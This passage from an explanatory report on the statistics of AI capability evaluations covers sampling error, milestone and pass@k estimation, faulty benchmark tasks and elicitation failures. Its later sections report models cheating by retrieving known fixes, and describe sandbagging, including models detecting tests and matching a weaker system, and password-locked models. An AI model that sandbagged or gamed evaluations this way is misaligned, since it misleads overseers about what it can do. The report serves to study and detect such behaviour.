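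*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses a related measure from psychology and medicine, the *intraclass correlation*, which here is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks. If that share is ρ, *K* runs of one task give as much information about the average score as *K*/(1 + (*K* − 1)ρ) runs on separate tasks. Under Wang's curve, ρ is one half, so five runs of one task give about as much information as 1.7 runs on separate tasks. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can find security flaws in general should therefore run it on several programs instead of one program many times.

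Questions can also be related. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. Miller corrects for this with *clustered standard errors*. For every pair of questions in the same group, the correction multiplies the two deviations from the average score and adds the products to the variance. If the model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, these products tend to be positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which translates 250 mathematics problems into several languages, it was 1.9 times as large. On the reading test RACE-H, the correction added 10%.

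A long list of capabilities has groups of this kind too, for example when dozens of entries use the same simulated network. These groups don't change the expected number of misses, but they make the actual number much less predictable. In the invented example, 66 of the 200 capabilities are expected to be missed. The standard deviation of that number would be about 7 if the capabilities were independent, and about 30 if they formed ten groups of 20 that always succeeded or failed together.

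Wang's measurements come from comparing two models on the same questions, which is where repeated answers help most. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes much of the variance between questions. The remaining variance is usually mostly between answers to the same question, which repetition can reduce. If two models answer each of HumanEval's 164 programming problems once and the evaluator compares only their average scores, the averages must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over many answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Repetition helps less when an evaluator tests whether a single model has a capability, because there is no second model's score to subtract.

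*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adds sources of error that the calculation usually omits, such as prompt wording and the choice of AI model that grades the answers. In the paper's safety and political-ideology applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

In the safety application, the choice of grader mattered most. Three graders rated 141 answers from four models, and differences involving the graders accounted for 73% of the variance. Using three graders and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would almost halve the standard error but require nine times as many scores. A design with five wordings and eight repetitions would require 120 times as many scores as the original and reduce the error only slightly further.

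More data can make a conclusion less trustworthy if all of it comes from one grader and one prompt. In Messing's simulation with 2,000 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the target value only 78% of the time. The intervals had been reasonably accurate with 100 matches, but the additional matches narrowed them around one grader's verdict.

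Intervals based only on repeated runs of the same tasks leave out even more uncertainty. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard publishes such intervals, and four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models appear clearly separated. When Messing also accounted for differences between tasks and scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

### Failures that repeat

In the hacking tests by Shi and colleagues, agents that failed a task mostly failed it again on a second attempt without guidance, because they tended to repeat their mistakes. Shi and colleagues give no figure for these unguided attempts, but even a second attempt with an explanation of the first failure added only 7.1 points to Claude Opus 4.5's score. If its attempts had been independent and the tasks equally hard, it would have gained about 22 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 4.8 points from the guided attempt, compared with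 9.5 under the same assumptions.

Very hard tasks would produce this pattern even if every run were independent. A *shared fault*, a single cause that makes many runs or many capabilities fail together, would produce it too. The difference matters for the budget because more runs will eventually solve a task with a 2% solve rate, but they won't help if a program the model needs won't start.

Return to the invented list and suppose that each capability has a 5% chance of a broken setup in which no run can succeed. The probability of a miss becomes

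0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

At a solve rate of 0.2, the expected number of misses among the 200 is 72 after five runs, 18 after 14, 10 after 38, and still 10 after a thousand. The chance of finding all 200, which was 95% with 38 runs each, drops to about 1 in 29,000. For a single capability, any number of failures in this setup is weaker evidence that the model lacks it than 14 failures in a setup known to work.

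That calculation assumes that setups break independently. If all 2,000 capabilities use one scaffold with a 5% chance of being broken, the expected number of misses is still about 10, but the evaluator will usually miss almost none and occasionally miss all 200 capabilities the model has. The average over many evaluations would be the same in both cases, but the risk of relying on a single evaluation would be very different.

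### Which conclusions survive the misses

A small budget is enough to estimate an average solve rate well. In the invented example without broken setups, the model succeeds in 2.9% of runs on average. Even one run per capability would estimate that figure with a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points, because lucky and unlucky runs balance out over 2,000 tasks.

The number of capabilities present is harder to estimate but can still come out nearly right. Five runs each, with one success required, would report about 223 capabilities when the model has 200, because the 88 false alarms more than make up for the 66 misses. An evaluator who knows the miss rate *M* and the false-alarm rate *F* can correct the total. If the evaluation reports *R* capabilities from a list of *N*, the estimated number present is

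(*R* − *NF*) / (1 − *M* − *F*),

which gives 200 here. The correction repairs the total only. The evaluator still has the wrong verdict on about 154 capabilities and doesn't know which ones.

Comparing two models can mislead, because their miss rates may differ. Suppose a second model has the same 200 capabilities but solves each task 30% of the time. Five runs would find about 166 of them, compared with 134 for the original model. The evaluator would wrongly report that the second model has 32 more capabilities, when it is only more reliable at the same tasks.

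The claim "none of these capabilities is present" is the most fragile. If a model has exactly one of 20 dangerous capabilities, with a solve rate of 0.2, five runs on each would miss it about a third of the time, assuming no lucky successes on the other 19. The claim "it has these and no others" is no safer. If the model had ten of the 20, each with the same solve rate, five runs on each would find all ten only about 2% of the time.

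*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) sets a useful standard for reporting negative results. The paper tests whether a model's behaviour has changed after further training, and whenever it finds no change, it states how large a change the test could have missed. By that standard, an evaluator who tested each of the 20 dangerous capabilities with five runs and saw only failures could say with 95% confidence that none has a solve rate above 70%, provided that every setup worked.

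## How can a low solve rate be estimated from few runs?

An ability that appears once in 400 runs is little use to an ordinary customer, but it may be enough for an attacker, who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. At a solve rate of 1 in 400, 1,000 independent attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success. An evaluator who makes 100 runs has a 78% chance of seeing no successes. In most of the remaining cases, the evaluator sees exactly one success and estimates a solve rate of 1%, four times the true value.

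Counting successes directly would take about 10,000 runs to reduce the standard error to a fifth of the true solve rate. At $10 a run, roughly what AISI paid on its hacking tasks, one capability would cost $100,000. Cheaper methods split the task into stages, extrapolate from many tasks at once, or extrapolate from the prompts that come closest to succeeding.

### Multiplying the solve rates of milestones

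Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the *milestone method* in 2024. The evaluator divides a task into stages that the model has to pass in order and runs the model several times at each stage, starting from a state in which the earlier stages are already complete. The estimate for the whole task is the product of the solve rates:

P(task) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ.

Suppose the task with a solve rate of 1 in 400 has two stages, breaking into a server and then copying a protected file, and the model passes each stage in one run out of 20. A hundred runs of the whole task give little information about the second stage, because about 95 of them fail at the first. With 100 separate runs of each stage, the evaluator should see about five successes at each, and multiplying the two rates gives 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400. The chance of getting an estimate of zero drops from 78% to about 1%,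 and the standard error falls from 0.50 percentage points to 0.16. If each stage takes half as long as the whole task, the total running time is about the same.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) found in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that the milestone method underestimates the true solve rate on many realistic tasks. They first tested ten short tasks, mostly with GPT-4o, running each whole task 100 times and each stage usually 100 times. When a run counted as a success only if it passed every stage in order, the milestone estimates agreed with the direct counts on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the measured solve rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on seven. The table gives percentages for four of the tasks.

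| Task | Correct final answer | All stages passed in order | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N | Expert completion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96 | 96 | 95 | 0.4 | 98 |
| Calculating quantities of freon | 91 | 58 | 56 | 0.2 | 24 |
| Solving puzzles in a series of folders | 79 | 46 | 39 | 0.4 | 37 |
| Modifying a program twice | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

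The milestone estimates are too low because a model can often reach the goal without completing the chosen stages in order. It may do them in a different order, skip one or guess an intermediate result. In the server example, the model might find an unprotected copy of the file elsewhere in 1 of every 100 runs, which would make the true solve rate about 1.25%, five times the estimate. The assumption of a single route is usually the first to fail. An attacker can use any route that works, so an estimate that counts only one makes the model look safer than it is.

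The prepared starting states can make the estimate too low or too high. In the program-modification task, the model passed the first stage in seven of 100 runs, and its solutions were poor. Starting the second stage from those solutions gave an overall estimate of 0.1%, while starting it from a solution written by a person gave 4.3%. The direct count was 1%, but that was a single success in 100 runs.

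### Paying an expert to choose the next step

For stages the model never passes, Phuong and colleagues used *expert best-of-N*. At each step, the model proposes *N* next actions, ranked by the probability it assigns to each. An expert picks the first one that makes progress. If that action is in position *i*, the evaluator multiplies the estimated solve rate by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)).

These factors add up to 1 over all positions, as probabilities should, but even the first position gets only 1/2. A model whose first proposal is right at each of ten steps would get an estimate of 1 in 1,024, even if it almost always completes the task without help. The model solved the doubling task in the table 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%, about what eight correct first proposals in a row would give. Højmark and colleagues found that the method underestimated the solve rate on every task, more severely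 than milestones did, which again makes the model look safer. They attribute the underestimates to the weighting.

In their replacement, the *expert completion ratio*, the expert counts how many of ten proposals make progress, and that share is used as the solve rate for the step. The results were usually much closer to the direct counts, but each came from only three runs. The method also assumes that a proposal the expert rejects could never have led to success. That assumption becomes less plausible as models get better at correcting their own mistakes.

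### Later work on rare successes

Højmark and colleagues suggested borrowing from the statistical literature on rare events, and several papers from 2026 have done so. One family of methods resembles milestones but scores how close an output comes to the event, so nobody has to define a sequence of subtasks in advance. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) writes a small probability as a product of larger ones, each the probability that a response reaches the next level of severity given that it reached the previous one. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), a related method that uses the model's internal activations estimated zero less often than the methods it was compared with.

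*Importance sampling* instead alters the model so that the event happens more often, and corrects for the alteration. If the original model produces an output *y* with probability *P*(*y*) and the altered model produces it with probability *Q*(*y*), each success counts as *P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*) rather than 1. A success that the alteration made 1,000 times more likely therefore counts as a thousandth of a success.

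Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, found the alteration by training the model's weights. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters, using more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. The events were properties of generated text, such as the presence of particular tokens. In the setting that was easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct counting for events rarer than one in 10 million, with training included. Long tasks with tools would be a much harder test. If the altered model rarely finds one of the main routes to success, most estimates will be too low.

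*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an attacker can make many attempts, the chance of success depends on how much progress a failure destroys. Suppose an attacker can make 100 attempts at single stages of the server task. If every failure means starting again from the beginning, the chance of completing both stages is about 21%. If the attacker keeps access to the server after a failed attempt to copy the file, the chance is about 96%. The milestone method gives 1 in 400 in both cases, because it estimates a single pass through the task.

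The same paper reanalyses a test by Phuong and colleagues in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four stages. With 97.5% confidence, the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 185 stage attempts if each failure erases all progress, but for only 10 if progress is kept. Both limits assume that there is no other way to complete the task and that the model would do no better in real use than it does when started from the prepared states. The paper therefore extends the milestone method to repeated attempts but does not remove the bias that Højmark and colleagues found.

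### Extrapolating pass@k

An evaluator who has made *n* runs at a task, *c* of them successful, can estimate pass@k without splitting the task at all:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The formula gives the share of all groups of *k* runs that contain at least one success. With one success in ten runs, for example, 126 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%.

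*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses this estimator, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, because it is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated evaluations. Putting the observed solve rate of 0.1 into the formula for independent runs instead gives 41%, and this method's estimates are too low on average.

The estimator only works up to *k* = *n*, because ten runs, for example, contain no group of 11. Testing more tasks doesn't remove this limit. Suppose an evaluator runs each of a million tasks once and the model succeeds at half of them. Every task might have a solve rate of 0.5, or the model might always solve half the tasks and never solve the others. The data would look the same, but pass@2 would be 75% in the first case and 50% in the second.

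*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that the same problem exists for any number of runs per task, except in special cases. It also shows that if a share *u* of the tasks remains unsolved after *n* runs each, the share unsolved after *k* runs always lies between *u*^(*k*/*n*) and *u*. DeepSWE-preview left 47% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks unsolved after five runs, so the unsolved share after 50 could be anywhere from 0.05% to 47%, even before allowing for sampling error.

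Anyone who wants a narrower answer has to assume something about how solve rates vary between tasks. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that they follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The probability of *s* successes in *b* runs at a task is then

C(*b*, *s*) × B(*s* + α, *b* − *s* + β) / B(α, β),

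where B is the beta function, a standard mathematical function. The evaluator finds the α and β that make the observed counts for all the tasks most probable, and then calculates

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + *k*) / B(α, β).

If the fit gives α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, which is Wang's curve for an average solve rate of 0.2, the model should solve 39% of the tasks within five runs and 78% within 1,000.

### Giving the hardest tasks more runs

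Kazdan and colleagues combine the fit with *dynamic sampling*, which always assigns the next run to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. This helps because, at large *k*, nearly all the uncertainty comes from tasks the model rarely solves. A task's pass@1000 is almost exactly 1 whether its solve rate is 0.25 or 0.75.

They also derive what the best allocation would be for a simpler estimator if the evaluator already knew every solve rate. The number of runs for a task should be proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)^(2*k* − 1)), which is largest at *p* = 1/(2*k*). For pass@1000, tasks with a solve rate of 1 in 2,000 should get the most runs, and tasks the model can never solve should get none. The practical rule can't distinguish these two kinds of task, so it gives many runs to both.

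Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of roughly 100 to 200 problems in programming, mathematics and jailbreaking (getting a model to answer requests it should refuse). They predicted pass@k for *k* up to 1,000 from an average of 1 to 100 runs per problem. Their predictions were at least as close to the measured values as those of two older methods. One, fitting a straight line on a logarithmic scale, sometimes predicted that the model would solve more than 100% of the problems. The other, a cruder way of fitting a beta distribution, consistently underestimated pass@k for large *k*.

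Most of the improvement seems to come from the better fit. In a simulation with 64 tasks and 256 runs, with equal runs per task, the typical error in pass@1000 was about 17 percentage points for the older beta method and 0.4 for the new fit. Adding dynamic sampling reduced the new fit's error to about 0.2. But the simulated solve rates followed a beta distribution, which favours a method that assumes one. In the real data, Kazdan and colleagues found it hard to separate the effect of dynamic sampling from that of the fit. Dynamic sampling has little or no advantage when most tasks are hard, because there are few easy tasks to take runs from. This would apply to a list of dangerous capabilities that the model mostly lacks.

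### When the beta curve is wrong

The first assumption to fail is usually the shape of the curve near zero, where the evaluator has the least data. A beta distribution gives no group of tasks a solve rate of exactly zero, so the predicted pass@k always approaches 100% as *k* grows. If some tasks are impossible for the model, it will look more dangerous than it is. Kazdan and colleagues saw this error in a simulation in which half the tasks were impossible for the model. The forecast can also be too high at moderate *k* if the model has more very low but positive solve rates than the curve predicts, or too low if it has fewer, which makes the model look safer than it is.

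Singh and Singh checked the beta fit on four sets of results from Llama 3 models and found errors in both directions. In three sets, the forecast share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 runs was between 4.5% and 29% above the top of the plausible range. In the fourth, on school mathematics problems, the forecast was too low by a factor of at least 85. The absolute error there was small, because the unsolved share was only about 0.2%, almost all of it from one hard problem out of 127.

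They also calculated the range of answers that the data alone would allow if the evaluator had unlimited tasks. With 16 runs per task, the highest possible unsolved share after 1,000 runs was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and benchmark. With 64 runs per task, the range on competition mathematics shrank to about 3%. A few dozen runs per task can therefore be enough to forecast the average well, but nobody can know in advance whether that will be enough for a new set of tasks. The forecast also describes the whole group, so it can't show whether the model has a particular capability if every run testing it failed.

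### Forecasting from the highest-risk queries

The pass@k methods assume that every run of a task starts from the same prompt. Real users word their requests differently, and a few wordings may work far better than the rest. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a small sample of queries to estimate how effective the best of many thousands will be.

They start by measuring each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and take the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries:

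−ln *p*ₘₐₓ(*n*) = *A* × *n*^(−γ),

where the fit determines *A* and γ. Suppose the best of 100 queries works once in 100 million attempts and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000. The logarithm has halved, from −8 to −4 in powers of ten. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase, the best of 10,000 queries will work 1% of the time and the best of 100,000 will work 10% of the time.

In the main test, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of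 the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. About a third of their forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

These tests mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities. In a smaller test with sampled answers, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the best query would work more than half the time. That required at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries.

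The forecast assumes that later queries come from the same source as the sample, an assumption an attacker would break first. An attacker who studies the model's refusals and adapts will find more effective queries than the sample predicts, so the model will look safer than it is. Jones and colleagues left changes in the source of queries for later work. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts using less computation per query, but it split one set of 7,725 paraphrased queries at random, so the two parts were alike. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method to agents' risk scores on new tasks, apparently its first use outside language-model behaviour.

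### From unwanted behaviour to capabilities

An evaluator could apply the same method to a capability by trying many prompts on one task, measuring the solve rate with each, and forecasting the highest solve rate among 10,000 prompts. This would work best for short answers whose probability the evaluator can calculate without sampling. For a task that takes an agent an hour, the evaluator has to run the task repeatedly and count successes. If a typical prompt has a solve rate of 1 in 400, five runs with each of 100 prompts would produce about one success in total. That is too few, because the method needs ten prompts with measurable solve rates, and a measured rate of zero gives no usable score.

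A model that refuses to give instructions usually still has the information, so some wording may bring it out, but a model that doesn't know how to do something may fail however the evaluator phrases the request. The power law's forecast approaches 100% as the number of queries grows, even for a capability the model lacks. In that case, a long extrapolation from a few lucky successes would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

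Attackers can switch scaffolds as well as reword prompts. Switching scaffolds roughly doubled one model's score in the hacking tests by Shi and colleagues. A forecast based on thousands of prompts in the weaker scaffold would contain no information about the better one, and would probably make the model look safer than it is.

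## Which failures do not go away with more attempts?

Running a task more times makes up for bad luck, but not for a fault that affects every run. For example, if the scaffold cuts off the last lines of the task instructions, every run fails. Every run also fails if the task's scoring marks correct answers as wrong, or if the model refuses to try or fails on purpose. An evaluator can't distinguish these failures from a missing ability by the scores alone, and has to read the transcripts, check the task or retrain the model.

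### Sorting failures by how easy they are to fix

In its guidelines for elicitation, METR sorts the causes of failure into three classes:

- *Spurious failures* have an easy fix that works on nearly every task. Examples are truncated instructions, refusals on ethical grounds, and answers that the model hands in unchecked with most of its token budget left.
- *Real failures* have no obvious fix. A model may misunderstand a difficult technical concept, for example, or lose track of something it read earlier in a long task.
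- *Tradeoffs* have an easy fix on any one task, but the fix may cause failures on others. A model that checks every step can run out of tokens on a long task, while one that checks less may make more mistakes elsewhere.

A model's bad habit is probably spurious if it recurs, usually causes errors in the same direction, and is noticeable to an attentive non-expert. One more line in the prompt might correct a model that always assumes its task is easy, but it would do little for a model that overestimates the tokens it needs on one task and underestimates them on the next.

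The evaluator first works on a *development set* of tasks, reading the failed runs, fixing their causes and rerunning the tasks. This continues until no spurious failures remain and the evaluator has dealt with either every major type of failure or the five most important ones. The model then attempts a separate *test set*. If a spurious failure appears there, the evaluator can fix it and rerun the task, repair the damage by hand and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. The evaluator does not correct real failures on the test set, and decides during development whether to correct each tradeoff there.

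Keeping the two sets apart shows whether the repairs work on new tasks. A much higher score on the development set than on the other set suggests that the repairs fit only the tasks the evaluator practised on. METR also treats it as a warning sign if excluding or repeating runs lowers the total score, because someone may be using the corrections to make the model look weaker.

Counting a spurious failure as a success keeps evaluators from missing a capability but risks false alarms. A model that refuses to write an attack program may also be unable to write one, so the evaluator learns more by removing the refusal and running the task again.

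METR based the three classes on its experience testing models. When it published the guidelines, it had not yet used them in a full evaluation or confirmed by experiment that the classes behave as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

The method also requires a lot of reading, because METR asks evaluators to read every test run that fell short of the best possible score and describe what went wrong. For the invented list of 2,000 capabilities with five runs each, they would have to read about 9,700 transcripts.

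### What 6,390 transcripts contained

Nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, each made ten attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag exercises, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. To examine this many transcripts, AISI combined human reading with automatic checks. It anonymised the models as A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, with one letter for each of the two developers.

Staff first read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks. They then measured the length of the transcripts and the kinds of messages in them, searched for telltale phrases, and had another AI model label messages from a smaller set of tasks.

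| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Transcripts containing a standard refusal | 30% for B4, 10% for B5 |
| Transcripts containing a usage-policy warning | 31% for B5 |
| Messages in which the model used a tool | Below 75% for B1, B2 and B3, against nearly 100% for a model that follows the scaffold's instructions |
| Messages that gave up, asked for more information or told the user what to do | 20–60% for B1, B2 and B3 on ten unsolved tasks |
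| Use of the model's reasoning mode | Very little by A3 and A4, although AISI had set it to "high" |
| Tool calls the software could not read | Negligible |

B4 often entered its refusals through the tool for submitting answers, so the scoring software would have recorded them as wrong answers. It used this tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve the tasks B4 had not tried.

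How much this affected B4's score over ten attempts depends on whether the refusals were random. If B4 had a 30% chance of refusing each attempt, it would refuse all ten attempts on only about one in 170,000 tasks. But if it always refused the same third of the tasks, as AISI's description suggests, ten attempts at those tasks provided no more information than one.

A good score doesn't rule out problems of this kind. B5 solved 55% of the tasks at least once, more than any earlier model from its developer, but AISI still found policy warnings in almost a third of its transcripts. The newest models avoided giving up partway, which suggests that some of these problems disappear as models improve.

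AISI applied some of its checks to only part of the data, and its results don't show which problems a better prompt or scaffold would have fixed. But they show that searching for a few phrases can find a fault that affects hundreds of runs, such as B4's refusals, which ruined at least 200.

The computers that run a test can also cause failures. METR's list of faults includes time limits that stop a run too early, tasks that move on while the run waits for a busy model, and security restrictions tighter than the evaluator intended. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, left tic-tac-toe out of their tests of two models because so many runs timed out. The timeouts either made the test very slow or made its results differ significantly between machines. Repeating the test on the same slow machine would have given the same wrong result. The missing software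 library in the tests by Yang and colleagues was the same kind of fault.

### Tasks that reject correct answers

Sometimes the task is faulty, even though the model and the scaffold both work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark.

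About a third of the 138 problems had tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one case, a program had to contain a function called "get_annotation" to pass, but that name wasn't in the problem description. Nearly a fifth of the problems had tests for features that weren't in the description.

If all 64 runs had failed on such a problem, the usual calculation would have put the solve rate below 5% with 95% confidence. That would have been correct for the problem as written, but it would have given almost no evidence about whether the model could repair the software. Faulty tests probably also explain why some problems remained unsolved in the 60,000 runs by Bjarnason and colleagues.

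OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

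The online post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's two estimates are higher partly because they also count solvable tasks whose tests are so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. Without the tasks where this was the main fault, the estimates fall to about 23% and 25%.

Broken tasks may be one reason McFadyen and colleagues gained so little from larger budgets on SWE-Bench Pro, because a model can't use more tokens to satisfy a requirement it hasn't been told about.

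Mathematics benchmarks have similar flaws, even when experts write and check the questions. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), followed in June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

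Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same. The faulty problems therefore seem to have had little effect on comparisons between models. Faulty problems do much more harm when an evaluator has only one problem for each capability, because a single error can then make an ability look absent in every model.

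The earlier example of 2,000 capabilities assumed 5% of setups were broken. The audits found faults three to eight times as often, although not all of them made a task impossible. A new list with thousands of tasks would probably receive less checking per task than these well-known benchmarks did. Short questions with simple answers may have fewer faults than programming projects or research mathematics problems.

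### Successes that do not show the ability

The best models went from passing 23.3% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks to passing 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI considers 27% to 34% of the tasks broken. If that is right, a model that passed only the sound tasks would score at most 66% to 73%, so at least 8 to 14 points of the top score come from broken tasks. Some of these successes were probably incomplete repairs that passed because the tests were weak. In other cases the model may have guessed the hidden requirement, remembered the solution or looked it up.

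The earlier audit found direct evidence of memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. While working on one of them, the model recalled which version of the software had introduced a setting that the hidden tests required. Every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some problems.

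A model with internet access can also find the answer during the run. In June 2026, the programming-tool company Cursor published an audit of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro. According to Hyrax (2026), the model had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of those runs. When Cursor blocked access to both, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Counting every retrieved repair as a failure would have given the model a score of about 32%, far below the 73% it reached without help. If blocking access did not hurt it on other tasks, the model could still solve about three quarters of the tasks for which it had previously looked up the answer. The best response to this kind of false success is therefore to remove the shortcut and run the task again. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial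 Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from project histories.

Time horizons can be even more sensitive to the counting rule. METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated.

Requiring several successes does not prevent this problem, because a model can find the same published repair every time. METR recommends filtering known solutions out of the training data. It also asks evaluators to collect specific evidence of memorisation, such as long word-for-word matches with an existing solution, before they exclude a task with a high score. Without that rule, someone could dismiss an unwelcome success as memorisation.

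### Failures that general training may not remove

A model is *sandbagging* when it deliberately underperforms in an evaluation. It might do this to avoid restrictions, or because someone trained it to. It could also learn similar behavior by accident. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a developer who tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but only makes the model less likely to show it.

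Developers can remove many kinds of underperformance by training a *helpful-only* model, which tries to carry out every request, including harmful ones. In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Clymer explains that this works if the underperformance is *unconcentrated*. This means a model that underperforms in the evaluation is likely to do the same during its general training, where the developer can correct it. Reluctance to do harm is probably unconcentrated, because a developer can include some dangerous tasks in the training.

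Underperformance is *concentrated* if it occurs on only a few tasks. General training may leave out those tasks, or include so few of them that failing them hardly affects the total training error.

Training on a sample of dangerous tasks doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a developer has ten such tasks and randomly chooses five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, that task has an even chance of being in the test set. The training may then leave the sandbagging in place, and the developer will take the low score as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

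Clymer thinks a sandbagging model faces a dilemma. If it fails at many tasks, training is more likely to remove the behaviour, but if it fails at only a few, the low scores stand out against its other abilities. Low scores stand out only if the evaluator knows what score to expect. It would look odd if a model that is good at programming failed to write simple programs. But nobody knows how good a model should be at an unusual skill, such as controlling its own internal activity to fool a monitoring tool, so a low score there might not surprise anyone.

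When Clymer wrote this, he did not think existing models could sandbag in this targeted way. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues cited experiments in which leading models detected that they were being tested, changed their behaviour as a result and adjusted their performance to match a weaker system. Taylor and colleagues thought monitoring would probably still catch sandbagging by the models of that time.

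### Recovering abilities hidden behind a password

Nobody knows everything an ordinary model can do, so it is hard to check whether an elicitation method has found all of it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password showed what the model could do, and they tried to recover that score without using the password.

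Most of the experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, which were small even at the time. The table shows how much data each training method needed.

| Training method | Hidden ability | Data | Amount recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good example answers | Programming, mathematics | Often one example, at most a handful | Most |
| Good example answers | Multiple-choice questions | A few hundred examples | Most |
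| Answers from a weaker model | Various | Any number of examples | Only part |
| Rewards for correct answers | Programming, explaining errors in programs | About 26,000 to 32,000 graded attempts | Most |
| Rewards for correct answers | Mathematics | About the same | Much less |

Multiple-choice questions needed more examples because each answer contains very little information, about one token according to *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* (Krasheninnikov, 2024). By contrast, a mathematics example shows the model a whole line of reasoning.

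Training with rewards needs a way to recognise correct answers, but no example answers. It failed in mathematics because the locked model hardly ever produced a correct answer to reward. In one method, the model made 640 attempts per round and trained on the best 64. At a solve rate of 1 in 400, a round would contain only one or two correct answers, and the rest of the 64 would be wrong. The training worked better when the locked model imitated a stronger one and succeeded more often. Reward-based training therefore has trouble with the same capabilities that repeated runs tend to miss.

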